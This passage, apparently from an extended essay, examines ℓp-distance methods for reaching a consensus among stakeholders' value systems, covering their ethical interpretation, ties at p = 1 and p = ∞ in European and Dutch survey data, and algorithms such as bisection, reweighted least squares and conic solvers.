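Even when distance is measured per person, minimising the sum of residuals maximises total welfare only under a further assumption, for instance that welfare falls by the same amount for every unit of residual, for every person and entry. A survey about values does not test that assumption, and a different one can change which p is utilitarian. If welfare falls with the square of the residual, the mean maximises total welfare and p = 2 is the utilitarian choice.

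With several entries, these simple premises also fail to justify both labels at once. If a person's welfare depends on the sum of their residuals, p = 1 is utilitarian, but the consensus that does best by the worst-off person is in the top right cell of the table, which U_p does not in general produce for any p. If welfare depends only on a person's worst entry, p = ∞ is egalitarian, but the utilitarian consensus is in the bottom left cell, which p = 1 does not produce.

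The names have changed since 1999, when González-Pachón and Romero wrote only of total and maximum disagreement. In *A general approach for computing a consensus*, Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodriguez-Aguilar minimise several of these distances within one problem. They associate Bentham with maximum freedom and Rawls with maximum fairness. Abia Alonso calls p = 2 "egalitarian" and keeps "fairness" for p = ∞.

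The best reply comes from the ethical interpretation that González-Pachón and Romero added in 2016, which treats people's disagreement with the collective position as a loss they suffer. Bentham and Rawls differ in how they combine these losses. Bentham adds them up, which corresponds to p = 1, while Rawls looks at the largest, which corresponds to p = ∞. Putting the two principles on one scale also lets a decision-maker work out how much of one to sacrifice for the other.

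The reply shows that the two ends have the right structure, but it assumes that a residual is a loss, which was the point at issue. González-Pachón and Romero themselves kept residuals and losses separate in 2011, when they used utility theory, distance functions and bargaining theory as three different ways of picking a social optimum and analysed how they differ. The assumption is most plausible where people mainly want to see their own values in a public statement, and weaker where the consensus leads to a decision that affects some of them far more than others. The 1999 wording does not depend on this assumption, because a council can always say truthfully that it minimised total disagreement, or the largest disagreement.

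### Comparing decisions instead of value systems

Residents may care more about what the council does with the consensus than about how close it is to their own numbers. A consensus close to a resident's numbers may not lead to decisions close to the ones that resident would make. Suppose two residents judge a wind farm against each value on a scale from −1 to 1, and each scores it by multiplying each judgement by the weight of that value and adding the results.

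| | Weight on cost | Weight on self-determination | Wind farm under cost | Wind farm under self-determination | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second resident | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Consensus, any p above 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both residents give the wind farm the highest possible score, for opposite reasons, yet its consensus score is neutral. If we add a battery that both judge at 0.1 under both values, it scores 0.1 with each resident and in the consensus. The consensus therefore ranks the battery above the wind farm, although both residents prefer the wind farm. This happens because the two-step form averages judgements and weights separately, while people's conclusions depend on the two together. Abia Alonso makes this objection in general terms.

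To avoid such results, Abia Alonso and colleagues propose Minimal Decision Divergence, the principle that the distance between two value systems should be proportional to how much the resulting decisions differ. In a participatory budget, each citizen's value system would lead to a list of funded projects, and the consensus should be the value system whose list is most like the citizens' lists. They leave the algorithm to future work and warn that methods tailored to one application may not be computationally tractable.

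The thesis works out a related version in which everyone shares one value interpretation and people differ only in their value weights. Each person's weights imply a score for every action, and the consensus weights minimise the ℓp distance between those scores and the consensus scores. This is still an ℓp-regression, with the table of judgements replacing the identity matrices in A. However, the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, and they can no longer be solved for one entry at a time.

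In the thesis's example, the same three people now give all their weight to one value each, the first to individual freedom, the second to environmentalism and the third to transport efficiency. The only action is commuting by private car, which scores 1 under freedom and −1 under the other two values in the shared interpretation. Minimising the distance between weights gives each value a weight of a third for every p. Minimising the distance between scores gives freedom a weight of 0 at p = 1, a third at p = 2 and a half at p = ∞. The resulting consensus scores are −1, −0.33 and 0, which are the median, mean and midrange of the three people's scores.

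The two approaches agree at p = 2 because the average of the scores is the score of the average weights. The thesis proves this, and also proves that they agree when there are only two values or only two people. (The wind farm falls outside these results, since the two residents there interpret the values differently.)

Its claim that the action-based consensus is unique for every p above 1 does not hold in general. In the commuting example, only freedom's weight affects the score, so the other two values can split the remaining weight in any way. A similar problem affects the thesis's larger test, on 36 European countries with four values and two actions. At p = ∞, the weight on permissiveness is 0.215 when the distance compares weights and 0.090 when it compares scores, and the top value changes from religiosity to liberalism. Yet the two consensus systems judge the actions nearly the same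 way. Under the thesis's table of judgements, they score divorce at 0.24 and 0.22, and parenthood by homosexual couples at −0.06 and −0.07. A council that wants to tell residents what they collectively care about should therefore be wary of action-based weights.

The distance between two people's scores also doesn't show whether they would make the same decision. A person who scores two projects at 0.51 and 0.49 is very near one who scores them at 0.49 and 0.51, but they fund different projects. Somebody with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 is much further from the first person but funds the same project. Comparing decisions would fix this, but the objective would jump whenever a tiny change in weights changed a choice, making it much harder to minimise. Comparing either scores or decisions also requires a list of actions in advance. Abia Alonso recommends comparing weights where the actions are still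 unknown, and comparing scores for closed problems such as participatory budgets.

The 2025 paper also criticises the inventors of the ℓp method for not studying its ethical properties, but this is only partly fair. The same paper says, when comparing aggregation with deliberation, that aggregation in general satisfies formal social choice properties. Lera-Leri and colleagues chose this family of distances partly because earlier work had already examined such properties. They cite *Properties underlying a preference aggregator based on satisficing logic* (2015), which analyses decisiveness, neutrality, anonymity, monotonicity and unanimity, and points out that an analyst can impose a missing property as a constraint.

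Several of these are easy to confirm for U_p. With equal influence weights, swapping two residents changes nothing (anonymity), and relabelling the values only relabels the consensus (neutrality). If everyone gives the same number for an entry, the consensus adopts it (unanimity), although at p = ∞ this requires solving entry by entry. But these properties concern one entry or one ranking at a time, while a value system combines preferences with interpretations. In the wind-farm example, the two residents agree on which option is better but disagree on every number except those for the battery, so unanimity about entries does not ensure that the consensus preserves their agreement. Constraining the second minimisation could not restore it either, because after the first the wind farm scores 0 under every possible set of value weights.

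## Solving it at p = 1, p = 2 and p = ∞

For most values of p, finding the consensus requires an iterative algorithm. At p = 1, p = 2 and p = ∞, standard methods give an exact answer. If no extra constraints link the entries, a spreadsheet can compute the consensus as the median (p = 1), mean (p = 2) or midrange (p = ∞) of the stakeholders' answers for each entry. However, at p = 1 and p = ∞ several value systems can tie as the closest to those answers, and software normally returns only one. In the European data, the choice among them determines which value ranks first at p = 1.

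### The two linear programmes

At p = 1 the linear programme has one extra variable, yᵢₕ, for each residual:

minimise Σᵢ Σₕ wᵢ · yᵢₕ

subject to −yᵢₕ ≤ x[h] − Tᵢ[h] ≤ yᵢₕ for every stakeholder i and entry h.

The inequalities keep yᵢₕ at least as large as the residual, and minimising the sum pushes it down until the two are equal. At p = ∞ a single bound, t, covers all the residuals:

minimise t

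subject to −t ≤ x[h] − Tᵢ[h] ≤ t for every stakeholder i and entry h.

The influence weights appear only in the first programme. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give both programmes for a general matrix A.

Every residual needs two inequalities, so the two programmes have the same number of constraints. They differ in the number of variables:

| Data | Residuals | Entries | Variables at p = 1 | Variables at p = ∞ | Constraints |
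|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European preferences | 136 | 4 | 140 | 5 | 272 |
| European judgements | 272 | 8 | 280 | 9 | 544 |
| Dutch rankings | 3,975 | 5 | 3,980 | 6 | 7,950 |
| Dutch judgements | 23,850 | 30 | 23,880 | 31 | 47,700 |

The European rows follow the 2022 encoding, which includes judgements of not acting and comparisons of each value with itself.

These programmes are small, and most of their content is redundant. At p = ∞, only the highest and lowest answers for an entry can restrict t, so 60 constraints are enough for the Dutch judgements. At p = 1, an analyst can sort the answers for each entry and take the middle one. The full programmes are useful when the consensus must meet further conditions, such as value weights that add up to 1, because the analyst can then no longer solve each entry separately.

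### The median and its ties

When influence weights differ, the p = 1 consensus is a weighted median, meaning any point with no more than half of the total influence weight on either side.

Suppose that, of the five residents who answered 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, the fifth has more influence and the others keep a weight of 1. If the fifth resident's weight is 3, the consensus is 0.3. If it is 5, the consensus is 1. If it is exactly 4, it equals the combined weight of the other four, and every number from 0.3 to 1 is optimal. The geophysicists Claerbout and Muir, who also minimised weighted sums of absolute values, accepted any value in such a range as a median.

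With equal weights, a tie occurs whenever the number of stakeholders is even and the two middle answers differ. The medians are therefore unique for the 795 Dutch residents but may not be for the 34 European countries.

On religiosity over permissiveness, 17 countries have grades below 0.5, from Czechia's 0.22 to Lithuania's 0.48. The other 17 range from Russia's 0.51 to Georgia's 0.94. Calculated from the published country table, the residuals add up to 6.14 for every consensus from 0.48 to 0.51. Lera-Leri and colleagues report 0.504 at p = 1 with equal influence weights and conclude that Europe prefers religiosity, though they call the preference barely noticeable. But 0.49 is an equally good solution and would put permissiveness first, so minimising total disagreement doesn't determine which value ranks higher here.

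For the Dutch rankings, Lera-Leri and colleagues treat two values as tied if their consensus positions differ by no more than 0.05. They don't apply a similar rule to the European grades, where 0.504 and 0.496 differ by only 0.008. A tolerance would catch this case because the published number happens to be near 0.5, but it is only a partial remedy. In other data, the tied range could be wide and the software could return a number far from the threshold.

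The same calculation for all five entries gives these ranges:

| Entry | All optimal values at p = 1 | Published, p = 1 | Published, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity over permissiveness | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.504 | 0.535 |
| Parenthood, under religiosity | −0.41 to −0.27 | −0.288 | −0.224 |
| Divorce, under religiosity | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| Parenthood, under permissiveness | −0.10 to −0.02 | −0.054 | −0.032 |
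| Divorce, under permissiveness | 0.31 to 0.32 | 0.318 | 0.315 |

Every published figure is within its range, so none is a mistake. At p = 1, the consensus on parenthood by homosexual couples is negative and the consensus on divorce is positive, whichever solution the analyst takes. Only the order of the two values is undetermined.

The algorithm affects which solution comes out. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programmes, stops at a corner of the set of solutions, where the consensus on each entry equals some stakeholder's own answer. It would therefore return 0.48 or 0.51 for the grade. The published −0.288 and −0.054 are not any country's answers, so the researchers' software must have stopped somewhere other than a corner.

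The width of a tie depends on the gap between the two middle answers. The widest tie is for parenthood under religiosity, where no country falls between Croatia's −0.41 and Hungary's −0.27. If answers had no gaps, there would be no ties. *A natural approach to the asymptotic mean value property for the $p$-Laplacian* (2016), a paper on differential equations, proves that a continuous function has a unique best constant approximation for every p from 1 to ∞, including p = 1, where it is the median.

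Adding stakeholders usually fills the gap, but not when opinion is polarised. If half of a town answers 0 and half answers 1, every number on the scale is optimal at p = 1, however large the town is. If one more person joins either camp, the consensus jumps to that camp's answer.

The Dutch judgements show the same all-or-nothing behaviour without a tie. Each judgement is 0 or 1, so the median is whatever the majority recorded. Even the most common link, between leadership and the option in which the municipality leads, appears in only 45.2% of residents' value systems. All 30 entries of the consensus are therefore 0 at p = 1, which means that under this consensus none of the six options promotes any of the five values.

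### The mean

At p = 2 the analyst can minimise the square of the norm instead, since the same x minimises both. Setting the derivative of ‖Ax − b‖² to zero gives the normal equations of least squares:

AᵀAx = Aᵀb

With the stacked A and b of the regression form, multiplying out gives

AᵀA = (w₁ + … + wₙ) · I and Aᵀb = w₁T₁ + … + wₙTₙ,

so x = (w₁T₁ + … + wₙTₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

At p = 2, the consensus is the weighted mean of each entry. It is always unique, because AᵀA is a positive multiple of the identity matrix and is therefore invertible. Lera-Leri and colleagues proved the result this way in 2022.

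For 0-or-1 judgements, the mean is the share of 1s. The p = 2 consensus on the Dutch judgements therefore contains 0.452 for leadership when the municipality leads, 0.396 for self-determination when residents do it themselves, and 0.349 for nature and landscape when generation is concentrated in a few large sites. Lera-Leri and colleagues point out that the p = 2 consensus on the rankings is the same as the average ranking that Siebert and colleagues had already calculated.

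For the Dutch council, p = 2 is much more informative than p = 1 or p = ∞. If the council scores each option from the consensus judgements and value weights, as in the wind-farm example, every option scores 0 at p = 1, because every judgement is 0, and 0.5 at p = ∞, because every judgement is 0.5. Both consensuses are unique, but the council can't use either to choose between the six options, because they all tie whatever the value weights are.

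In the European data, the solution at p = 2 determines the order of the two values. The consensus grade for religiosity is 0.535 at p = 2 and 0.548 at p = 3. The solution is unique for any finite p above 1 because the sum of powers is then strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere and so cannot have a flat bottom.

### The midrange and its alternatives

With a single entry, the midrange is the only solution at p = ∞. For religiosity over permissiveness, the highest value is Georgia's 0.94 and the lowest is Czechia's 0.22, so the consensus is 0.58, which is 0.36 from each.

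With several entries, the programme minimises only the largest residual across all entries. The minimum, t*, is half the widest range of answers for any entry. If the answers for an entry run from a lowest value l to a highest value u, any consensus value from u − t* to l + t* is optimal. The midrange is the centre of this interval, which shrinks to a single point only for entries with the widest range.

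For the European judgements t* is 0.775, the figure behind the two papers' different results for divorce under permissiveness. That entry is not the only one with room to move:

| Entry | Range of answers | All optimal values at p = ∞ | Midrange | Published 2022 | Published 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parenthood, under religiosity | −0.83 to 0.54 | −0.235 to −0.055 | −0.145 | −0.158 | −0.148 |
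| Divorce, under religiosity | −0.50 to 0.56 | −0.215 to 0.275 | 0.03 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Parenthood, under permissiveness | −0.85 to 0.70 | −0.075 only | −0.075 | −0.077 | −0.077 |
| Divorce, under permissiveness | −0.45 to 0.76 | −0.015 to 0.325 | 0.155 | 0.234 | 0.159 |

The interval for divorce under religiosity includes zero. Both papers report that the consensus slightly accepts divorce at every p, but at p = ∞ their objective allows −0.2 equally well, which would mean divorce demotes religiosity. The published figures, 0.029 and 0.027, nearly agree, so readers could not guess this from them. The disagreement over the other divorce entry is easier to notice but less serious, because almost all of that interval is positive.

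All four 2024 figures are within 0.004 of the midrange, a difference that rounding in the country table can explain.

A tie at p = 1 arises within a single entry, when the stakeholders split evenly, whereas a tie at p = ∞ arises when one entry is so contentious that the others no longer affect the maximum. Adding a very divisive action to a survey can therefore widen the range of p = ∞ consensus values for all the other actions. This doesn't happen with the Dutch judgements, because all 30 entries range from 0 to 1 and none can change without increasing the maximum.

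### Choosing among equally good solutions

The most transparent remedy is to publish the whole range of optimal values. Without extra constraints, an analyst can read this range directly from the data, as in the tables above. With constraints, the analyst first solves the linear programme to find the minimum objective, then adds a constraint that the objective may not exceed this minimum and finds the lowest and highest values each entry can take. This requires two more linear programmes per entry, or 60 for the Dutch judgements. If the range for a grade includes 0.5, the analyst should report that the two values tie.

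(With constraints, the ranges need care. Each end is attainable, but not always in combination with the ends of the other ranges, since a high weight on one value may require a low weight on another.)

A council that needs a single number can take the limit of the solutions as p falls to 1. Each of these solutions is unique, and their limit is one member of the tied range. For p slightly above 1, a stakeholder at distance d pulls on the consensus with strength dᵖ⁻¹, which is close to 1 + (p − 1) · ln d. When equal numbers of stakeholders lie on each side, the 1s cancel, leaving only the logarithm terms. At the limit, the product of the distances to the answers below therefore equals the product of the distances to the answers above. Jackson (1923), in *Note on Quartiles and Allied Measures*, proved that this limit exists and is unique, for quartiles and other percentiles as well as the median.

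Suppose four residents answer 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 1. Any number from 0.1 to 0.6 is a median and so minimises the ℓ1 distance. As p decreases to 1, the ℓp consensus approaches 0.4, where the product of the distances to the two lower answers equals the product of the distances to the two higher ones (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.2 × 0.6). The usual convention of taking the midpoint of the medians would give 0.35.

The two conventions give opposite rankings for the European grade for religiosity. The midpoint of the tied range is 0.495, which puts permissiveness first. Jackson's limit is about 0.509, which puts religiosity first, because the more religious countries are on average further from the centre and shift the limit slightly towards religiosity. For parenthood under religiosity, Jackson's limit is about −0.275 but the published figure is −0.288, so the published solutions do not follow Jackson's rule either.

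The median selected by the limit depends on which family of norms is used to approach p = 1. Tsang and Pereira (2017), in *Defining a Unique Median via Minimizing Families of Norms*, constructed another family of strictly convex norms that also converges to the p = 1 norm but selects a different median. An analyst who has already decided to use ℓp distances has a reason to prefer Jackson's limit, but that reason may not satisfy a resident who asks why the town's priorities came out as they did.

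Moving the European consensus from 0.48 to 0.51 brings it 0.03 closer to 17 countries and takes it 0.03 further from the other 17. These changes cancel out in the sum of residuals, so the utilitarian principle gives no reason to prefer either value. An analyst could add a second principle, such as choosing the p = 1 solution with the smallest maximum residual. That would give 0.51, because Georgia is the country furthest away. This rule is reasonable, but it adds an egalitarian concern to a calculation that the council may have chosen because it was utilitarian. The council should decide on the rule before it sees the results.

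At p = ∞ the egalitarian principle itself suggests how to break ties. After making the largest residual as small as possible, the analyst does the same for the largest of those that can still change, and so on. Social choice theorists call this kind of rule leximin. The European judgements take four rounds:

1. Parenthood under permissiveness has the widest range, so the first round fixes it at −0.075, with a largest residual of 0.775.
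2. Among the other three entries, parenthood under religiosity has the widest range. The second round fixes it at −0.145, with a largest residual of 0.685.
3. Divorce under permissiveness follows at 0.155, with a largest residual of 0.605.
4. Divorce under religiosity comes last at 0.03, with a largest residual of 0.53.

The result is the midrange of each entry. For divorce under permissiveness, replacing the 2022 figure of 0.234 with the midrange reduces Armenia's residual from 0.684 to 0.605 and raises Sweden's from 0.526 to 0.605. An egalitarian should welcome this change because Armenia started further from the consensus.

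The ℓp solution also approaches the leximin solution as p rises to ∞, because each entry can be solved separately at any finite p and its solution moves towards that entry's midrange. When the entries are linked, a more general theorem shows that ℓp solutions in a linear subspace converge to the leximin solution, which approximation theorists call the strict uniform approximation. They call following the solutions as p rises the Pólya algorithm. Egger and Huotari (1990) build on this result in *Rate of convergence of the discrete Pólya algorithm*, proving that the distance to the strict uniform approximation shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by p. They also warn that linear programming may not return this solution when there are several solutions at p = ∞, which seems to have happened with the 2022 figures.

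Convergence at this rate can be slow. *Rate of Convergence of the Discrete Polya Algorithm from Convex Sets* (Marano, Navas and Quesada, 2002) gives an example with two opposed camps of unequal weight, where the distance to the limit shrinks no faster than 1/p. The Dutch judgements have the same form. Only about 3 of the 795 residents link leadership to becoming a major energy supplier, and at p = 100 the consensus on that entry is still 0.486 rather than 0.5. An analyst who wants the p = ∞ answer should therefore calculate the midranges directly instead of approximating it with a large p.

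*The convergence of the best discrete linear Lp approximation as p → 1* (1983) shows that the solutions to linear ℓp problems also converge as p falls to 1. The limit is the only solution of a further, non-linear optimisation over all the p = 1 solutions. This extends Jackson's result to problems with linked entries, such as the thesis's action-based method, which compares people's scores for actions. In those problems, however, the limit determines the scores but not necessarily the weights behind them, so it would not determine the weights left undetermined in the commuting example.

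The theorem for p = ∞ still applies if the consensus has to satisfy linear equations, such as value weights adding up to 1, but it does not generally extend to inequalities, such as non-negative weights or a fixed order of values. Marano and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in a general convex set, the ℓp solutions need not converge to the strict uniform approximation unless the p = ∞ problem has only one solution. With inequalities, increasing p towards infinity and applying leximin in rounds may therefore produce different value systems, so the analyst has to choose between the two rules.

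## Solving it for values of p in between

No formula as simple as the mean or the midrange gives the consensus at p = 1.5 or p = 3, so an analyst has to compute it iteratively. If no constraints link the entries, a short routine that repeatedly halves an interval is enough. Lera-Leri and colleagues used iteratively reweighted least squares, a more elaborate algorithm that can handle linked entries, but its convergence is guaranteed for fewer values of p than they state.

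### Why there is a single best answer

Each term of the objective, wᵢ · |Tᵢ[h] − x[h]|ᵖ, is convex for every p ≥ 1, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A sum of convex terms is also convex, so if no small change improves a candidate, no large change will either.

When p is above 1 and finite, the objective is strictly convex, so there is exactly one consensus. If two candidates tied for the lowest sum, the candidate halfway between them would have a lower sum, which is impossible.

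When the analyst compares people's scores for actions instead, the same argument shows that the residuals are unique, but not that the value weights producing them are.

### Bisection

At the minimum, the pulls from the two sides balance. For one entry and p above 1, the condition is

Σ wᵢ · (x − aᵢ)ᵖ⁻¹ over answers below x = Σ wᵢ · (aᵢ − x)ᵖ⁻¹ over answers above x.

As x rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so comparing them shows whether x is too high or too low. Bisection uses this to halve the interval that contains the consensus at each step. For the five residents who answered 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, with equal influence weights and p = 3, it begins like this:

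| Candidate | Pull down | Pull up | The consensus is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.540 | 0.250 | lower |
| 0.25 | 0.088 | 0.565 | higher |
| 0.375 | 0.253 | 0.391 | higher |
| 0.4375 | 0.381 | 0.316 | lower |
| 0.40625 | 0.313 | 0.353 | higher |

Ten steps narrow the interval to less than 0.001, and twenty to less than a millionth. The result is about 0.418 at p = 3 and 0.456 at p = 4.

Adil, Kyng and colleagues (2022) note in *Fast Algorithms for $\ell_p$-Regression* that the exact solution may not be a rational number when p is not 1, 2 or ∞. Here, the solution at p = 3 is (√274 − 4)/30, which is irrational. The analyst therefore has to choose a precision, but two or three decimals are plenty for survey data.

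Each entry can be solved separately, so the council needs only this routine to compute an unconstrained consensus. A laptop can run twenty steps for each of the 30 Dutch judgements, about half a million powers in total, in under a second. Bisection on the published country table gives a European grade for religiosity of 0.547 at p = 3 with equal influence weights. Lera-Leri and colleagues report 0.548, and rounding in the table can explain the difference.

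The Dutch judgements do not even need bisection. If a share s of residents recorded a 1 and the rest a 0, the balance condition reduces to

x / (1 − x) = (s / (1 − s))^(1/(p − 1)).

For leadership when the municipality leads, the share s is 0.452 and the consensus x at p = 3 is 0.476. For nature and landscape under large-scale sites, s is 0.349 and x is 0.423. A larger share always gives a larger x, so the order of the 30 judgements is the same for every finite p above 1. Because every share is below a half, each judgement rises towards 0.5 as p grows.

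### One step of reweighted least squares

Iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS) replaces the ℓp minimisation with a series of weighted least squares problems. It writes |r|ᵖ as |r|ᵖ⁻² · r², where r is a residual, and treats the first factor as a fixed weight calculated from the current estimate. Each iteration solves the weighted problem, then recalculates the weights.

For a single entry, each step is a weighted mean. Starting at 0.32, the mean of the five answers, the residuals are 0.32, 0.22, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.68. At p = 3 these are also the weights. The weighted mean is 0.732/1.36 = 0.538, well beyond the true consensus of 0.418. The next step goes back to 0.32, and the estimate alternates between the two for ever. Other values of p behave differently:

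| p | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | True consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.320 | 0.419 | 0.364 | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.382 |
| 3 | 0.320 | 0.538 | 0.320 | 0.538 | 0.320 | 0.418 |
| 4 | 0.320 | 0.749 | 0.146 | 0.946 | 0.120 | 0.456 |

At p = 4 the estimate never converges and ends up jumping between about 0.12 and 0.95. It stays within the range of the answers because it is a weighted mean of them.

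The method overshoots because it treats the weights as fixed, although they change with the estimate. As the estimate moves away from a resident, that resident's pull grows p − 1 times as fast as the fixed weights imply, so the step is p − 1 times as long as it should be. Close to the solution, each step multiplies the error by 2 − p. This factor is −0.5 at p = 2.5, so the error halves and changes sign. At p = 3 the factor is −1, so the error changes sign but doesn't shrink, and at p = 4 it is −2, so the error doubles and changes sign.

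This fits results from earlier work that Adil, Peng and Sachdeva (2019) report in *Fast, Provably convergent IRLS Algorithm for p-norm Linear Regression*. The basic method converges reliably for p between 1.5 and 3, but often diverges by p = 3.5.

Dividing the step by p − 1 turns it into a step of Newton's method, a standard algorithm that uses the slope and curvature of the objective. At p = 3 the estimates then go from 0.320 to 0.429 to 0.4185, the last of which is correct to three decimals. The shorter step is not always enough for larger problems. *Analysis and algorithms for $\ell_p$-based semi-supervised learning on graphs*, a 2019 paper on labelling data from few examples, warns that Newton's method can be slow for p above 2 unless it starts near the solution. It recommends solving for a small p first and using each solution as the starting point for the next p. This suits a council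 that wants to compare several values of p anyway.

### What p-IRLS changed

Adil, Peng and Sachdeva's version, called p-IRLS, starts from the least squares solution and makes three changes to the basic method:

- It adds the same small amount to every weight. When p is above 2, a residual near zero has a weight near zero, so the least squares problem puts almost no cost on making that residual large. The added amount prevents such moves.
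- It uses the least squares solution only as a direction, and searches along it for the step length that lowers the true objective most. The objective therefore never rises.
- It keeps an upper estimate of how far the objective is from its minimum. When a step makes too little progress, the algorithm halves this estimate, which also reduces the amount added to the weights.

The algorithm stops when the estimate is small enough to guarantee that the sum of p-th powers is within a chosen fraction ε of its minimum. For a matrix with m rows, the number of steps is at most a constant times

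p^3.5 · m^((p − 2)/(2(p − 1))) · log(m/ε).

The power of m never exceeds a half, so the bound grows no faster than about the square root of the number of rows. In the experiments, though, the number of steps hardly changed with the size of the problem and grew at most in proportion to p. On a desktop computer, random problems with 1,000 rows and 850 columns took 60 to 80 steps and at most 2.5 seconds, even at p = 50. Adil, Peng and Sachdeva found p-IRLS 10 to 50 times faster than CVX, a general-purpose optimisation package for MATLAB.

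This speed matters little for an unconstrained consensus of value systems, because each row of the value-system matrix has only one non-zero number, whereas the random matrices link every entry to every other.

### The range of the guarantee

The convergence guarantee for p-IRLS covers only p ≥ 2, although Lera-Leri and colleagues say in both value-system papers that they chose IRLS because it is the only approach guaranteed to converge for any p. The guarantee is enough for the 2024 paper, where they restrict p to whole numbers and do not need IRLS at p = 1. In the 2022 paper, however, they plot consensuses for a range that includes values between 1 and 2, which the guarantee does not cover.

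Those results may still be correct, since an algorithm can work without a proof. But bisection is the better choice for computing the consensus at p = 1.5, because it works for every finite p above 1. Below p = 2, plain reweighting can also get stuck if the estimate lands exactly on one resident's answer, because a residual of zero produces an infinite weight.

p-IRLS is not the only approach with a guarantee either. Adil, Kyng and colleagues point out that interior-point methods, which solve convex problems by moving through the inside of the permitted region, have covered every p from 1 to ∞ since 1994. A 2018 method that changes p gradually covers every p strictly between 1 and ∞. What Adil, Peng and Sachdeva achieved was narrower but still important: the first IRLS algorithm with a proof of fast convergence for every finite p from 2 upwards.

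### Later algorithms

Research since 2019 has improved both the theoretical bounds and practical speed. In the algorithm of Adil, Kyng and colleagues, the number of steps grows at most about as fast as the cube root of the problem's size. For the 23,850 rows of the Dutch judgements, the cube root is 29 and the square root is 154, although both bounds include further factors. The algorithm relies on complicated subroutines, and Ene, Nguyen and Vladu (2025), in *Improved $\ell_p$ Regression via Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares*, consider it impractical to implement.

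Ene and colleagues' own algorithm matches that bound with a simpler reweighting scheme and runs 1 to 2.6 times as fast as p-IRLS on average. At p = 8, on a household electricity dataset with 1.8 million rows and 11 columns, it took 15.7 seconds, while p-IRLS took 32. Their algorithm also handles p between 1 and 2 by solving an equivalent "dual" problem with the exponent p/(p − 1), so a problem at p = 1.5 becomes one at p = 3. They tested this at p = 1.1 and p = 1.9.

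A 2022 method by Jambulapati, Liu and Sidford is more relevant to the shape of value-system data, because the main part of its bound depends on the number of columns instead of the number of rows. The Dutch judgements have only 30 columns. *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (2026) improves that method for finite p of 2 or more by removing an equation that the algorithm had to solve to choose each new point.

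*The dual IRLS scheme for (hyper-)graph $p$-Laplacians and $\ell^p$ regression* (Storn, 2026) uses the dual problem in the opposite direction, for large p. When p is above 2, the dual exponent is below 2, where plain reweighting converges. At p = 4 the dual exponent is 4/3, and each step near the solution multiplies the error by 2 − 4/3, or about 0.67, instead of by −2. At p = 80 the factor is 0.987, so the error still shrinks, but slowly. Storn tested the scheme on random matrices with 5,000 rows and 4,500 columns. Newton's method was by far the fastest at p = 10, but it failed to converge at the largest exponents. p-IRLS became numerically unstable at p = 80. Storn's scheme converged in every test and was the fastest at p = 20, 40 and 80.

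### Constraints and conic solvers

A council may want value weights that add up to 1 and are never negative, or a consensus that keeps certain values in a fixed order. p-IRLS accepts linear equations but not inequalities. General convex solvers accept both if the analyst writes the powers in a form they recognise.

One such form is the power cone. The analyst scales each residual by wᵢ^(1/p) to get r, adds a variable s for each r and one variable t for the whole problem, and then minimises t subject to

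|r| ≤ s^(1/p) · t^(1 − 1/p) for every r, with all the s adding up to t.

Raising each inequality to the power p and adding them gives Σ|r|ᵖ ≤ tᵖ, so the smallest possible t is the ℓp distance. Solvers such as MOSEK and Clarabel accept power cones directly.

Older solvers may accept only second-order cones, which express conditions such as r² ≤ q. The analyst can combine these to express higher powers. For p = 4, the conditions r² ≤ q and q² ≤ s ensure that s is at least r⁴. Repeated squaring is enough whenever p is a power of 2, but other rational values of p need less direct constructions. This may be why Adil, Peng and Sachdeva found that CVX ran much faster when p was a power of 2.

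Two nested bisections can handle the ordinary constraints on value weights, that they are non-negative and add up to 1, without a conic solver. Under these constraints, the net pull must be the same for every value with a positive weight, but it need not be zero. The inner bisection finds the weights for a given net pull, setting any negative result to zero, and the outer bisection adjusts the pull until the weights add up to 1. A conic solver is useful for more complicated constraints, or when the analyst compares scores for actions and every row involves several weights.

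### Numerical trouble at large p

Large powers can exceed the range of ordinary computer arithmetic. The smallest positive number in standard double precision is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, and anything much smaller underflows to zero. Near the consensus of the five residents, the largest residual is about 0.5, so the sum becomes zero above about p = 1,075 and every candidate in that region appears to fit perfectly. With rankings, the sum can overflow instead, because a residual of 4 raised to the power 512 exceeds the largest double-precision number.

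A flat objective causes trouble much earlier. At p = 100, the sum of powers is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ at the mean, 0.32, and about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ at the consensus, which is almost exactly 0.5. A solver that starts at the mean and stops when the possible improvement falls below 10⁻¹⁰ would therefore return the mean. An analyst might wrongly conclude that raising p had made no difference.

The remedy is to divide every residual by the largest one, R, before taking powers:

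U_p = R · (Σ wᵢ · (|rᵢ|/R)ᵖ)^(1/p).

Here the sum covers all residuals, and wᵢ is the influence weight of the person each residual belongs to. The largest ratio is now 1, so the sum cannot underflow to zero. Any term that still underflows is too small to matter. In bisection, dividing both sides of the balance condition by Rᵖ⁻¹ has the same benefit and does not change which side is larger. In their experiments, Adil, Peng and Sachdeva similarly kept the distances near 1 by running the algorithm once, dividing b by the final distance and running it again.

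Even with good scaling, an accurate objective does not ensure an accurate consensus. Adil, Peng and Sachdeva prove an upper limit on the error in any single entry, but this limit shrinks only with the p-th root of the error in the objective. At p = 10, making the limit ten times smaller requires making the error in the objective 10¹⁰ times smaller. Their experiments showed much the same relationship. Bisection avoids the problem because it directly narrows the interval containing the consensus.

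### Mixing the two ends instead

An analyst who wants a compromise between majority and minority does not have to use intermediate values of p. Another option is to combine the objectives at p = 1 and p = ∞, using a coefficient λ between 0 and 1:

minimise λ · Σᵢ Σₕ wᵢ · yᵢₕ + (1 − λ) · t

subject to −yᵢₕ ≤ x[h] − Tᵢ[h] ≤ yᵢₕ and yᵢₕ ≤ t for every stakeholder i and entry h.

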